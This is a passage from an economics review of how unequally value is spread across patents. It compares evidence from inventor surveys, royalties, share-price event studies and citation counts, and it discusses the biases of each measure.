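With the value classes numbered from 1 to 10, inventors averaged 3.49 and managers 3.35, so inventors gave values about 17% higher than managers did. Most of the difference came from large firms, where inventors tend to be further from commercial decisions. Gambardella and colleagues conclude that inventors overestimate only slightly.

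Inventors and managers agreed much less on individual patents. They chose the same class for 110 of the 354 patents (31%) and were within one class for 68%. For about one patent in ten they were at least three classes apart, which usually means one value was more than ten times the other. The published counts imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the two sets of answers.

Errors of this size make patents look more unequal than they are, because some ordinary patents end up in high classes and some valuable ones in low classes. If inventors and managers make independent errors of similar size, about half the variance in the logarithm of reported value is error. Removing that error from the whole PatVal sample would reduce σ from 2.0 to about 1.4, and the top 1%'s share of total value from 38% to about 19%.

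This correction is rough and may be too large for the most valuable patents, since people probably remember a great success better than a minor patent. The French test can't show whether it is too large, because neither the inventors nor the managers put any of the 354 patents in the top class, and each group put only one in the class below. The test supports the inventors' general picture of ordinary patents, but it doesn't check their answers above €300 million.

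### German inventors and the law

German inventors often have a better basis for estimating an invention's value than inventors elsewhere. A 1957 law requires German employers that claim an employee's invention to pay reasonable compensation, based on the invention's expected value. In PatVal, 61% of German inventors had received money for their patent, compared with 28% in the United Kingdom, the next highest of the five countries with usable data.

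German inventors also gave lower values, estimating that 4.9% of their patents were worth €10 million or more, compared with 10.0% in the United Kingdom and 8.2% in the Netherlands. If the compensation process gives Germans a more realistic idea of value, inventors elsewhere may be overestimating. Gambardella's published means and medians are adjusted for this difference.

The law is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the French and Italian shares were almost as low, at about 5.5%. German inventors were also more likely to work for large companies, which can patent minor inventions cheaply and leave more of their patents unused. The compensation figures may also be biased, since an employer pays less when it puts a low value on the invention.

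### Which patents entered the samples

PatVal oversampled important patents so that enough of the rare, very valuable ones would appear. The teams selected every patent that another party had formally opposed or a later patent had cited, and a random sample of the rest. Opposed or cited patents made up 43.2% of the final sample, compared with 28.5% of the patents it was drawn from.

Giuri and colleagues found that weighting the answers to correct for this changed the results little, except at the very top. The correction can't remove the excess over the fitted lognormal there either. Even if every patent in the top class had been opposed or cited, proper weights would lower the class's share of answers only from 0.8% to about 0.5%, which is still roughly nine times the share the lognormal predicts.

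Other kinds of selection are harder to correct. Only a third of the contacted inventors responded, with rates ranging from 20% in the United Kingdom to 67% in Italy. Patents filed at the European Patent Office are also probably more important than those filed in a single country. Gambardella therefore warns that the surveys overstate the value of a patent drawn at random, and that the vast majority of patents have no value. Adding those worthless patents would lower the mean and median but increase the share of value held by the top 1%.

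### When one invention has several patents

Suppose five patents protect a drug, and nobody can make the drug without infringing all of them. Anyone who buys one of the patents can stop the drug's sale, so an honest owner would ask for nearly the drug's full value for each patent. A researcher who adds up the five answers then counts the same profit five times. This problem is probably common, because 45% of PatVal patents belonged to a group that depended on one another technically or for their value.

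PatVal inventors outside France also valued these groups as a whole. They put 1.8% of the groups above €3 billion, which is hard to believe. Double counting may have inflated this share, since several patents from one very valuable group could enter the sample separately.

InnoS&T used only the value of the whole set, which avoided adding up overlapping answers. Dividing that value by the number of patents, as in the last row of the table of survey estimates, makes the result easier to compare with PatVal. But it also spreads the value evenly across the patents in a set, which hides any inequality among them.

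A larger set of patents doesn't necessarily contain a better invention, either. Gambardella reports that, for the same amount of research work, a set with twice as many patents is worth nearly twice as much. Some of the increase reflects more complex inventions with more uses, but some comes from stronger protection against rivals.

Large sets are also over-represented, because a set of twenty connected patents is twenty times as likely to enter a random sample of patents as a patent that stands alone. Larger sets tend to be worth more, so the InnoS&T mean of €10.5 million is probably well above the mean value of an invention.

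## Evidence from profits, licence income and share prices

Some inventions leave a financial record, so estimates of their value need not depend on anyone's memory or pride. Universities record their royalties, drug companies report sales, and investors know what their investments in start-ups returned. These records usually cover a few hundred inventions at most. Share prices offer evidence on almost two million patents, but estimating a patent's value from share prices requires strong assumptions.

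### Realised returns

*Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compares eight data sets. In each set, the top 10% of inventions or companies captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. Two of the sets come from the survey of German patents that reached full term. Scherer and colleagues describe all eight, with the drugs divided into two periods. The last column of the table gives the σ of a lognormal distribution with the same top share, calculated from that share.

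| Data set | What it records | Number | Top 10% holds | Matching σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German patents, German owners | Survey values | 772 | 88% | 2.5 |
| German patents, American owners | Survey values | 222 | 81–85% | 2.2–2.3 |
| Harvard licences | Royalties, 1977–95 | 118 | 84% | 2.3 |
| Licences of six US universities | Royalties in one year, 1991 to 1994 | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 2.7–2.8 |
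| Start-ups, Venture Economics | Value of venture capital investments | 383 | 62% | 1.6 |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh | Value of venture capital investments | 670 | 59% | 1.5 |
| Newly listed technology companies | Share values at the end of 1995 | 110 | 62% | 1.6 |
| New drugs, 1970s | Discounted profits | 98 | 55% | 1.4 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | Discounted profits | 66 | 48% | 1.2 |

The licence figures are the most direct measure of what patents earn their owners. Each observation is a bundle of patents that a university licensed together. Royalties are only part of an invention's profit, because the licensee keeps the rest. The records also leave out unlicensed patents, and adding them would raise the top share further. The six universities' royalties may look more concentrated than Harvard's partly because each figure covers a single year. In any one year some licences have hardly begun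 to pay and others have nearly run out, whereas the Harvard figures add up royalties over 18 years.

New drugs have the least concentrated returns. The economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon estimated profits by applying the same margin to every drug's sales and discounting the result to the launch date. If the best-selling drugs have higher margins, which Scherer and colleagues consider plausible, true profits are more concentrated than estimated. Several patents often protect one drug, so returns may be less unequal across drugs than across single patents.

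Selection may matter more than either. The samples contain only drugs that reached the market, and the less profitable half of those from 1980–84 earned 8% of the profits. If four candidates had failed for each of the 66 that succeeded, the top 10% of all 330 candidates would be the more profitable half of the marketed drugs, with 92% of the profits. The top 10% of university licences earned about the same share of licence income.

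Company values, too, are less unequal than patent values, probably because a company's value combines several inventions, but a few companies still account for much of the total. Scherer and colleagues followed 110 venture-backed high-technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. They imagined an investor who set aside $1,000 for each company in January 1983, kept the money in the Nasdaq share index until the company's shares went on sale, and then bought them. By the end of 1995 the $110,000 would have grown to $534,580, slightly more than the $501,908 from leaving it all in the index. Adobe Systems, Concord Computing and Amgen made up 39% of the final sum, while the 35 companies that had lost their stock market listing made up 4%.

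The initial search for companies had missed Microsoft, where the same $1,000 would have grown to $129,958. Including it would have raised the total by almost a quarter. Samples of a hundred or so can therefore misrepresent the top of the distribution, even when the accounts are accurate.

Among the companies that survived, values became steadily more unequal between 1987 and 1995. Companies seldom go public before they have shown that a product works, so Scherer and colleagues attribute much of the later inequality to how customers and regulators responded. This fits Pakes's finding that patent owners learn a great deal about their patents' value after they file. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that a technology programme should not be judged by its number of failures, and that even a large portfolio of projects leaves its backers with considerable risk.

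### From a share price to the value of a patent

Most companies don't report what each patent earns. But when investors learn that a company has won a patent, the change in its market value that day should reflect what they think the patent is worth. Economists call a study of such changes an event study. An early one, *Patents, Spillovers and Competition in Biotechnology*, examined more than 600 patents, most of which belonged to 20 leading biotechnology firms. It valued core patents in highly contested research areas at $13 million to $21 million each.

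In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues applied the idea to patents granted to publicly traded US companies between 1926 and 2010. The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day, so they took each company's share-price return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtracted the market's return. They chose three days because trading in a company's shares is unusually heavy on the first days after a grant.

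What remains is a return R with two parts:

R = v + ε.

Here v is the part of the return due to the patent, as a fraction of the company's market value, and ε is the effect of all other news about the company. Over three days ε is usually far larger than v, so the raw return is a very poor estimate of a patent's value.

To filter out the noise, Kogan and colleagues assume that ε follows a normal distribution centred on zero. They assume that v follows the positive half of a normal distribution, since a patent should not make its owner poorer. The expected value of v for a given return is then

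E[v | R] = δR + √δ σ_ε φ(a)/Φ(a), with a = √δ R/σ_ε,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The term σ_ε is the standard deviation of the other news, which varies by company and year. The signal-to-noise ratio δ is σ_v²/(σ_v² + σ_ε²), where σ_v is the spread of the normal distribution from which v takes its positive half. Kogan and colleagues estimated δ from the extra volatility of share prices after a grant. Squared returns were only about 1.5% higher than at other times, which gave a δ of 0.0145. They used this value for every company and year.

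The last step turns the fraction into dollars:

ξ = E[v | R] × M / [N(1 − π)].

M is the company's market value on the day before the grant, and N is the number of patents it received that day. The total value is divided equally among those patents. The probability that an application succeeds, π, is about 56%. Investors already expect this, so the share price should include 56% of the patent's value before the grant, and the grant adds only the other 44%. Dividing by 0.44 multiplies every estimate by 2.27.

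Suppose a company worth $10 billion, with a σ_ε of 3%, receives one patent. If its shares move exactly with the market, the formula gives the patent a value of $66 million. The value is $69 million if the shares beat the market by 3%, and $62 million if they lag it by 3%. For a company worth $100 million whose shares also beat the market by 3%, the value is $690,000. The company's size affects the estimate much more than how its investors react, because little of an ordinary price movement is likely to be news about the patent.

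Kogan and colleagues give examples of patents that drew unusually large share-price reactions. Shares in Genex, a biotechnology firm, beat the market by 67% in the three days after it received a patent on single-chain binding proteins. Amazon's shares rose 34%, adding $900 million to its market value, after it patented the use of electronic shopping carts to generate recommendations. They contrast these with an IBM patent on reserving a place in the queue for an aircraft toilet, which IBM later allowed to lapse. IBM's share price fell slightly, and they write that their method would value the patent at almost nothing. But a slight fall barely lowers the estimate, and IBM's huge market value raises it. The estimate could be small only because the method divides the total among all the patents IBM received that day.

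### The published estimates

Of the 6.2 million US patents granted from 1926 on, Kogan and colleagues matched 1,928,123 to listed companies and had enough data to value 1,801,879. The table gives the results in 1982 dollars and the filtered return E[v | R] before conversion into dollars.

| Point in the distribution | Value of patent | Filtered return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st percentile | $0.01 million | 0.11% |
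| 25th percentile | $0.73 million | 0.20% |
| Median | $3.2 million | 0.27% |
| Mean | $10.4 million | 0.32% |
| 75th percentile | $9.1 million | 0.37% |
| 90th percentile | $22.1 million | 0.53% |
| 95th percentile | $38.2 million | 0.68% |
| 99th percentile | $121.4 million | 1.07% |

The mean is 3.2 times the median. In a lognormal distribution with that ratio, σ is 1.5 and the top 1% of patents would hold 21% of the total value. Even if every patent in the top 1% were worth only $121.4 million, they would together hold 12% of the total value. Both shares are well below the 38% to 53% that the inventor surveys imply.

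We should expect some of the gap, because the surveys asked for valuations in hindsight, while share prices reflect only forecasts, which vary less than outcomes do. The two kinds of evidence may also measure different things. A company already has the invention when the patent office makes its decision, so investors mainly learn from a grant that the company can exclude competitors. The change in the share price should then be closer to the value of the patent right than to the invention's whole profit, though investors can also learn something about the invention itself from the grant.

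Kogan and colleagues concede that their median patent value looks too high compared with the much lower values in the PatVal survey. They suggest that listed companies may have better patents than other owners, and that one grant may raise hopes for a company's later applications. The median also depends on their assumptions about v, and fell to $1.8 million when they allowed its underlying normal distribution to have a nonzero mean. They argue that differences between patents can be meaningful even if the average is wrong.

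### Errors that run against true value

Later studies have questioned those differences too. In *Revisiting the Private Value of Scientific Inventions*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) warned researchers not to use the published values in their current form to compare the average worth of different kinds of patent. Their revised paper, *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (2026), explains the problem in full.

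Each estimate is an expected value given a noisy signal, and expected values vary less than the quantities behind them. If x is the true value and r the return, the law of total variance gives

Var(x) = Var(E[x | r]) + E[Var(x | r)].

The last term is positive unless the return reveals the value exactly, so the estimates have a smaller variance than the true values. The error, E[x | r] − x, therefore has a negative covariance with x, which means the method tends to undervalue the best patents and overvalue the worst. Arora and colleagues show in simulations that the estimates are also less skewed than the true values.

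The signal is so weak, with δ at 0.0145, that the filtered values for one company's grants in one year have only about 0.5% of the variance of the true values, even if every assumption of the method is correct. The method also assumes that v follows the positive half of a normal distribution, which has no heavy tail. The top 1% then holds 3.6% of the total, less than under an exponential distribution. Kogan and colleagues tried both an exponential distribution and the heavy-tailed Cauchy, and the filtered returns had correlations of 84% to 89% with the originals. But a high correlation across all patents can't show which distribution describes the few most valuable ones.

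Arora and colleagues also object to a common use of the estimates. The method assumes that all the patents a company receives in a year come from a single distribution. A researcher who uses the results to test whether, say, science-based patents are worth more than others has therefore already assumed that they are not, and the estimates will understate any real difference.

They tried two alternatives on 1.4 million patents from 1980 to 2019. One gives each of two groups its own distribution and signal-to-noise ratio. The other skips the filter and compares share-price returns directly, which avoids the filter's assumptions but keeps all the noise. The table's two middle columns give differences in estimated value after allowing for company, year and technology. The last column compares the share-price responses to grants.

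| Comparison | Original method | Separate distributions | Unfiltered response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large inventor teams against small ones | +2.5% | +26% | 67% larger |
| Science-based patents against others | +1.5% | +15% | About twice as large |
| Companies that own more stages of their production against others | +0.6% | +14% | 158% larger |
| Inventors all abroad against at least one in the US | −0.8% | −13% | No clear difference |

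In every row, the original method gives a gap in the same direction as the separate distributions do, but many times smaller. The alternatives give conflicting results for foreign inventors in the last row, which is a reason for caution about them.

Arora and colleagues accept the method for some purposes. When researchers use the estimates to predict something else, such as whether a company will renew a patent, the errors don't bias the result as long as the method's assumptions hold, though the usual standard errors are too small. They advise against comparing patent values across companies or industries, because using the same δ for all of them automatically gives higher patent values to companies with more volatile share prices.

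### Patents granted on the same day

A chapter of Kreyer's *From Knowledge Access to Economic Value* (2025), written with Jonathan Federle and Dietmar Harhoff, examines two further weaknesses of the original method. The method divides the total value equally among the patents a company receives on the same day, so its estimates show no inequality among them. About 85% of the patents in the data went to companies that received at least one other patent that day. Apple received 43 patents on 3 May 2022, and the method values each at $77.58 million in 1982 dollars. IBM received 41 on 5 April 1994, valued at $3.37 million each.

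The constant signal-to-noise ratio, δ, causes the other problem. Fifty patents should usually bring more news than one, and so move the share price more, but a constant δ makes the expected amount of patent news the same in both cases. Kreyer argues that this overstates the value of patents that a company receives alone or in small groups.

Her revised method lets the variance of v rise with the number of patents relative to the company's market value. It then divides each day's total unequally among the patents, based on features investors could see at the time, such as the number of claims, the earlier work the patent cites, and the size of the economies in which the company sought protection. In a version that takes its weights from inventors' own valuations of 3,874 patents, Apple's most valuable patent of the day is worth $222 million.

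Unequal weights restore some of the missing skew, but the amount depends on how Kreyer calculates them. In the version with the most skew, the regression predicted a negative value for about half of all patents, and she replaced each negative prediction with $50,000 before dividing the day's total. This replacement therefore creates part of that version's gap between the best patents and the rest.

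### Random dates and the chance of a grant

If grants move share prices, the method should give different results when it uses the wrong dates. But Lu (2019), in a master's thesis, assigned random grant dates to the patents and got similar signal-to-noise ratios and patent values. Lu also found that the average effect of a grant on share price was statistically indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for how the company's shares usually move with the market and for the day of the week. Returns tend to be lower on Mondays and Tuesdays and higher later in the week, which can distort a window that always starts on a Tuesday.

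Kogan and colleagues had also run a placebo test, moving each grant to a random date in the same year and repeating this 500 times. Patents that later patents cited more often had slightly higher values when the real dates were used, but this relation disappeared with random dates. The test compared patents within the same company and year, so differences in company size could not affect it. The two results are compatible because random dates can reproduce the general level of the estimates, which depends mostly on the company's market value and volatility, while the real dates add a small amount of information about individual patents.

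Griep (2016), in *A Patent-Level Measure of Innovation Based on Stock Market Reactions*, tried the method in 27 countries and detected patent-related price movements in only ten.

Wang (2023), in *Valuation of Patents using Stock Market Responses*, criticises the fixed 56% chance of success because an application's chances decline the longer it waits after publication. If investors give a pending application only a 30% chance, the grant is a bigger surprise and reveals 70% of the patent's value, so the right multiplier is 1.43 instead of 2.27. Wang studied patents that were their owner's only grant of the day and found that ignoring this decline overstates their average value by more than 50%.

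With that correction, Wang defends the general approach. Values estimated from share prices when the patent office published the applications were distributed very similarly to those estimated at grant. Errors for single patents also partly cancel when many are added together, so the estimated total can be fairly accurate. Such totals are useful for measuring a whole industry's inventions, but they don't help to identify the few that account for most of the value.

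### How much of the tail is company size

The table of published estimates suggests that company size accounts for much of the tail. The filtered return at the 99th percentile is four times the median return, while the dollar value at the 99th percentile is 38 times the median value. Most of that increase must come from differences in companies' market value and in how many patents they receive at once.

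Regressions by Kogan and colleagues support the same conclusion. Citations, technology class and year explain 21% of the variation in the logarithm of patent value. Adding the company's market value raises this to 71%, and including a separate effect for each company in each year raises it to 95%. The remaining standard deviation of the logarithm is only about a fifth of the original. If σ fell by the same proportion, from 1.5 to 0.3, the top 1% of a company's patents in a given year would hold about 2% of their total value.

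The filter and the equal split both suppress differences in value between a company's patents, however large the true differences are, so the near-equality within companies is not evidence about the inventions themselves. The surveys and licence records do not impose this equality, and in them the best patents are worth hundreds or thousands of times as much as ordinary ones.

The link between value and company size may be partly real, since only a large manufacturer can use an improvement in millions of products. *The Value of U.S. Patents by Owner and Patent Characteristics*, which relies on renewal fees instead of share prices, found that small owners' patents were worth much less than those of large corporations. Kogan and colleagues also checked whether δ differed with company size and found similar values for all but the smallest companies. But that test concerns all the news from a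 day's grants, and large companies tend to receive more patents at once.

Kreyer's revisions show how much the highest values depend on these choices. The table covers 2.7 million patents granted between 1970 and 2022, with values in millions of 1982 dollars.

| Method | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 11.9 | 3.7 | 128.5 | 2,683 |
| Revised signal, equal split | 2.6 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 54 |
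| Revised signal, weights from inventors' valuations | 2.6 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 222 |
| Revised signal, weights from patent features | 2.6 | 0.9 | 22.7 | 318 |

Revising the signal reduces the value of the most valuable patent from $2.7 billion to $54 million, and no choice of weights raises it above $318 million. Part of this reduction, however, follows from Kreyer's own assumption about size, which makes the variance of v proportional to N/M. Before the day's return is taken into account, the expected v is then proportional to √(N/M), the value of all the day's patents to √(NM), and the value of each patent to √(M/N). The original method makes the value of each patent proportional to M/N for companies with equally volatile shares. If one company is a hundred times as large as another and both receive one patent, the larger company's patent starts out a hundred times as valuable under the original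 method and ten times as valuable under the revised one. Share prices contain too little news about patents to change either starting ratio by much.

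## Evidence from patent citations and patent texts

Renewal fees, surveys and share prices all measure a patent's value to its owner, whereas citations depend mostly on what other people do later. When a new patent refers to an earlier one, the earlier patent gains a forward citation, and researchers can count these for millions of patents in every field. *Abrams et al. on Patent Value and Citations* (2014), a post on the law blog Written Description, calls patent counts weighted by citations the most popular measure of the value of innovation.

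### Why a citation might be a sign of importance

A patent cites earlier patents because it cannot claim what they had already disclosed. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001) explain in *The NBER Patent Citations Data File* that US applicants must disclose any relevant earlier inventions they know of, but that the examiner decides which ones the patent cites. A patent with many forward citations, meaning citations from later patents, therefore appears relevant to a lot of later work.

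Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, gives an economic reason why citations may indicate an invention's value. Most citations come from later patents in the same narrow field, and those patents result from expensive research by companies that hope to profit from it. If companies are still doing such research years after the original invention, that invention has probably proved valuable.

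Some citations are weaker evidence of influence than others. In *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, Sanditov (2005) points out that examiners and attorneys add many of them, and that inventors often first hear of the earlier patent when they apply for their own. Such a citation still shows that two inventions are related and which came first, but the later inventor may not have drawn on the earlier invention at all.

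### Making counts comparable

Whether ten citations is a lot depends on the patent's age, its field and the patent office's citing habits. Half the citations in US patents go to patents at least ten years older, and a quarter go to patents at least 20 years older, so a recent patent has received only a fraction of its eventual total. The average US patent cited 4.7 others in 1975 and 10.7 in 1999, partly because computerised files made earlier patents easier to find. Patents in computing and communications received up to 12 citations on average, about twice as many as mechanical patents.

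Hall and colleagues describe two corrections. The simpler one divides a patent's citation count by the average for patents from the same year, the same field or both. A patent with 11 citations in a group that averages 10 scores 1.1, the same as one with 22 citations in a group that averages 20. A patent with 3 citations in a group that averages 1 scores 3. But division also removes real differences. If computing patents really are more important than mechanical ones, dividing by field averages hides that difference and makes inventions as a whole look more equal than they are.

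The other correction uses a statistical model to separate the effects of a patent's age, changing citation habits and the quality of each year's inventions. This requires assuming, for example, that heavily and lightly cited patents collect citations on the same schedule, and that this schedule stays the same over the decades.

### How unequal the counts are

The table combines Trajtenberg's and Sanditov's counts with a much larger set from Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*.

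| Patents | Number | Citations counted | Mean | Highest count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US patents on CT scanners, 1971–86 | 456 | Within the field, to 1986 | 2.0 | 72 |
| US patents by US inventors, filed in 1989 | 50,263 | To 1999 | 6.8 | 245 |
| European Patent Office, 1989 | 61,799 | To 1999 | 1.6 | 82 |
| US patents, 1982–2015 | 4.7 million | First five years | 3.4 | At least 1,042 |

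Among the CT scanner patents, 47% received no citations and another 17% received one. In the largest set, at least a quarter of patents had none after five years, the median patent had one, and about 5% had more than 12.

Citations are still less concentrated than the values in the inventor surveys. The top 10% of the CT patents received 54% of the citations, and the top five, about 1% of the patents, received 17%. In the surveys, the top 1% of patents held an estimated 38% to 53% of the value.

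### CT scanners and social value

Trajtenberg tested whether patent citations reflect social value, which few other studies have measured. He studied computed tomography (CT) scanners, which use X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. They reached US hospitals in 1973, and about 20 companies soon competed to improve them. Trajtenberg collected the prices and technical features of every scanner on the US market up to 1982, and details of more than 2,000 sales to hospitals. He used the hospitals' choices to estimate how much they would pay for better features. He measured the value of a year's innovation as the benefit to buyers of having that year's range of scanners instead of the previous year's. He then multiplied this by the number of current and expected future buyers to get the total gain. The manufacturers as a group made no net profit over the period, so the buyers' benefit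 was the whole social gain.

Innovations from 1974 and 1976 accounted for 79% of the gains over the ten years. Patenting peaked in 1977, with 115 applications, but that year's innovations brought only 6% of the gains.

Trajtenberg then compared the yearly gains with two patent indices. One was a simple count. The other gave each patent one point plus one for each citation:

weighted count = Σ(1 + C_i),

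where C_i is the number of citations to patent i. He also tried raising C_i to a power, which gives heavily cited patents extra weight if the power is above 1. The table shows the correlations for patents granted to scanner manufacturers, with the gains measured three months after the patents.

| Patent index | Correlation with gain per buyer | Correlation with total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple count | −0.08 | 0.13 |
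| Weighted by citations | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Weighted by citations to the power 1.3 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Simple patent counts were almost unrelated to the gains. They correlated closely with research and development spending (up to 0.93), so they measured companies' effort. Weighted counts best matched the gain per buyer when each patent's citations were raised to the power 1.3, and the total gain when the power was 1.1. If a patent's value does rise with its citations to the power 1.3, the value of inventions is more unequal than citation counts suggest. The five most cited patents then make up 23% of the weighted count, compared with 12% when every citation has the same weight.

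These results come from ten yearly observations in one field. A correlation of 0.76 from ten independent observations has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.94. Trajtenberg also picked the time lag and the power that gave the best fit, which makes the correlations look stronger. The test compares years, so it can't show whether citations identify the most valuable patents within a year.

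### Tests against private value

Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Inventions*, counted citations to 964 German and American inventions from the survey of full-term German patents. The more an invention was worth to its owner, the more citations its patent received. Full-term patents also received significantly more citations than those their owners had let lapse.

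Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg's *Market Value and Patent Citations* compares the patents of more than 4,800 US manufacturing firms over 30 years with each firm's Tobin's Q, the ratio of its market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Patent counts weighted by citations correlated more strongly with market value than simple counts did, mainly because investors put a high value on firms with very highly cited patents. This fits Trajtenberg's finding that citations are more informative when there are many of them. But firms with highly cited patents may have other strengths that raise their share price, such as talented researchers or a well-known brand.

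All these studies show that more citations go with higher value on average, but the relation is very weak for single patents. Gambardella and colleagues compared the PatVal inventors' valuations with four indicators: citations, the patent's own references, its number of claims and the number of countries where the owner applied for protection. Together the four explained 2.7% of the variance in value. Citations explained as much as the other three combined.

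If citations alone account for half of that 2.7%, their correlation with the logarithm of value is about 0.12. A patent one standard deviation above the average in citations would then be worth about 27% more than a typical patent, while an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of value multiplies value by about 7.6. Errors in the inventors' answers partly explain why the indicators are so weakly related to value. But even if half the variation in those answers is error, as the comparison with French managers suggested, the four indicators would explain only about 5% of the variance in true value.

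Evidence that doesn't rely on inventors' opinions shows the same pattern. *The Value of U.S. Patents by Owner and Patent Characteristics*, which estimates value from renewal fees, found that highly cited patents were worth more, but that citations explained little of the variation in value. Citations are therefore much more useful for comparing large groups of patents, where errors tend to cancel, than for identifying a great invention.

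### Valuable patents that few others cite

Among the most valuable patents, citations may even fall as value rises. Abrams, Akcigit and Grennan, in *Patent Value and Citations*, obtained revenue figures for tens of thousands of patents held by non-practising entities, firms that earn money from patents without making the products. Citations rose with value at first and then fell, so the most valuable patents had fewer citations than patents of intermediate value.

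Their explanation is that patents can make money in two ways. Productive patents protect useful advances that later inventors build on and cite, while strategic patents protect their owners by discouraging others from working in the same area. A successful strategic patent is worth a lot, but fewer later patents exist to cite it. As this explanation predicts, Abrams and colleagues found more strategic patents in fast-moving fields and among inventors who used divisional applications, which split one application into several.

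This result doesn't contradict Trajtenberg's, because he measured social value. It is harder to reconcile with the high market value of firms that own very highly cited patents. The sample may partly explain this. Non-practising entities look for patents they can license or enforce, and these may differ from those manufacturers use in their own products. The revenue data are proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

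Share prices also offer little support for using citations to value the most exceptional inventions. *When creation and capture diverge* compared forward citations with share-price reactions to patent grants and found no correlation among these inventions. But this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because correlations tend to shrink when researchers look only at the top of a distribution, and share-price reactions contain very little information about a single patent.

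### Citations that lead to more citations

A patent that already has citations is more likely to receive more. An inventor or examiner who reads a recent patent may also cite the patents it references. A heavily cited patent may also attract researchers to its field, who then cite it.

In *Topology and evolution of technology innovation networks*, Valverde, Solé and colleagues (2007) analysed 2.8 million US patents and 18 million citations. Among patents of the same age, the chance of a new citation was roughly proportional to the number of citations a patent already had. Ageing counteracted this advantage, as inventors gradually lost interest in older patents.

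Sanditov asked whether such feedback could account for all the inequality among patents filed in the same year. In his model each patent is an urn and each citation is a ball that drops into one of the urns. The chance that the next ball lands in urn i is

p_i = (v₀ + c_i^α) / Σ_j (v₀ + c_j^α),

where c_i is the number of balls already in the urn. The constant v₀ gives patents with no citations a chance of getting their first. The exponent α sets the strength of the feedback (it isn't the tail index of a Pareto distribution). The model has no term for the quality of an invention, so patents with equal counts always have equal prospects.

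With α = 1, a patent's attraction rises linearly with its citations. This version matched the numbers of lightly cited US patents from 1989 but predicted too few with very high counts, because linear feedback in a fixed group of patents leads to an exponential tail and the actual tail was heavier. Stronger feedback solved the problem, with the best fit at α = 1.26 for the US patents and 1.3 for those at the European Patent Office. With α = 1.26, a US patent with 100 citations is about 16 times as likely to receive the next citation as a patent with 10, compared with nine times under the linear version.

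The stronger version matches the US counts up to about 150 citations, which covers 99.98% of the patents. It also fits patents on data processing, with the same α but a higher v₀, so the result doesn't come only from mixing fields with different citing habits. With any α above 1, a single patent would receive nearly all new citations in the very long run, but ten years is far too short for that to happen.

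The good fit does not show that all inventions start out equal. Better inventions would attract more citations every year, so past citations would predict new ones even without feedback. Suppose each patent has a fixed quality, drawn once from a gamma distribution, and receives citations at random in proportion to that quality. This model gives every possible sequence of citations the same probability as the linear urn model does, so we could not distinguish the two models even with a full record of who cited whom and when. A heavier-tailed distribution of quality could probably reproduce the high counts too.

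Sanditov argues that the feedback can come from real gains in value, because an invention becomes more valuable when others build on it, as complementary products appear and engineers learn to use it. On this view, a patent's citations can reflect its current value even if luck decided which of several equally good inventions took the lead.

### Why a citation count is not a measure of size

If citations strongly attract further citations, two equally good inventions can end up with 5 and 50 citations because one had an early lead. Citation counts would then exaggerate how unequal inventions are. But Trajtenberg found that value rose faster than citations, which suggests that the counts understate the inequality. So we can't conclude that a patent with 100 citations is ten times as valuable as one with 10.

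Even the shape of a citation distribution may have little to do with value. Okamura (2025), in *Hidden memory and stochastic fluctuations in science*, modelled citations to scientific papers as a mixture of cumulative advantage and random swings in attention. In the model, citation counts were lognormal when the swings tended to reverse and followed a power law when they tended to continue. If patents behave similarly, citations could be more unequal in one field than in another only because attention persists for longer, which is a problem for comparing fields such as AI by their citation counts.

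### Measuring influence from the text

Researchers can also look for influence in patent texts, without relying on citations. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) compares the wording of patents and treats a patent as significant if it differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. The first patent to describe a new kind of laser would score highly if later patents used its vocabulary and earlier ones did not. Ashouri and colleagues explain that the method adjusts the importance of each term over time, because a word that is new in one decade can be common in the next.

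The text measure predicts a patent's future citations and correlates strongly with its market value. It also works for patents issued before 1945, when citation practices were less standardised. But similar wording doesn't prove influence. If ten companies independently enter a new field in the same year, all their patents may resemble later ones, although at most a few of them shaped the field. Agreement with citations and share prices also can't show that the measure avoids the faults of both.

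### Disruption, and top scores for obscure patents

Some researchers ask whether an invention replaced earlier technology or built on it. The best-known measure is the CD index, by Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith, which looks at whether later patents cite an invention together with its own references. It is

CD = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k).

N_i is the number of later patents that cite the invention but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite both, and N_k is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. If 100 later patents cite only the invention, 20 cite both and 80 cite only its references, the index is (100 − 20)/200, or 0.4.

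An obscure patent can easily score higher. If a single later patent cites it and no later patent cites its references, its score is 1/1, the maximum. Ashouri and colleagues found that 53% of the US patents with the maximum score had one citation and another 23% had two. Leaving N_k out of the formula, as some researchers have suggested, gives almost a third of all patents a score of at least 0.9. Multiplying the index by the number of citations can instead make a heavily cited patent look extremely disruptive even when its CD index is close to zero.

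A patent or paper with no references also gets the maximum score as soon as anyone cites it. Critics argue that such cases make science falsely appear to have become less disruptive over time. In response, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Funk co-wrote it, so it isn't a neutral review, but it includes studies that don't use citations. In one of these, based on patent texts, the average disruptive potential of US patents fell by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak.

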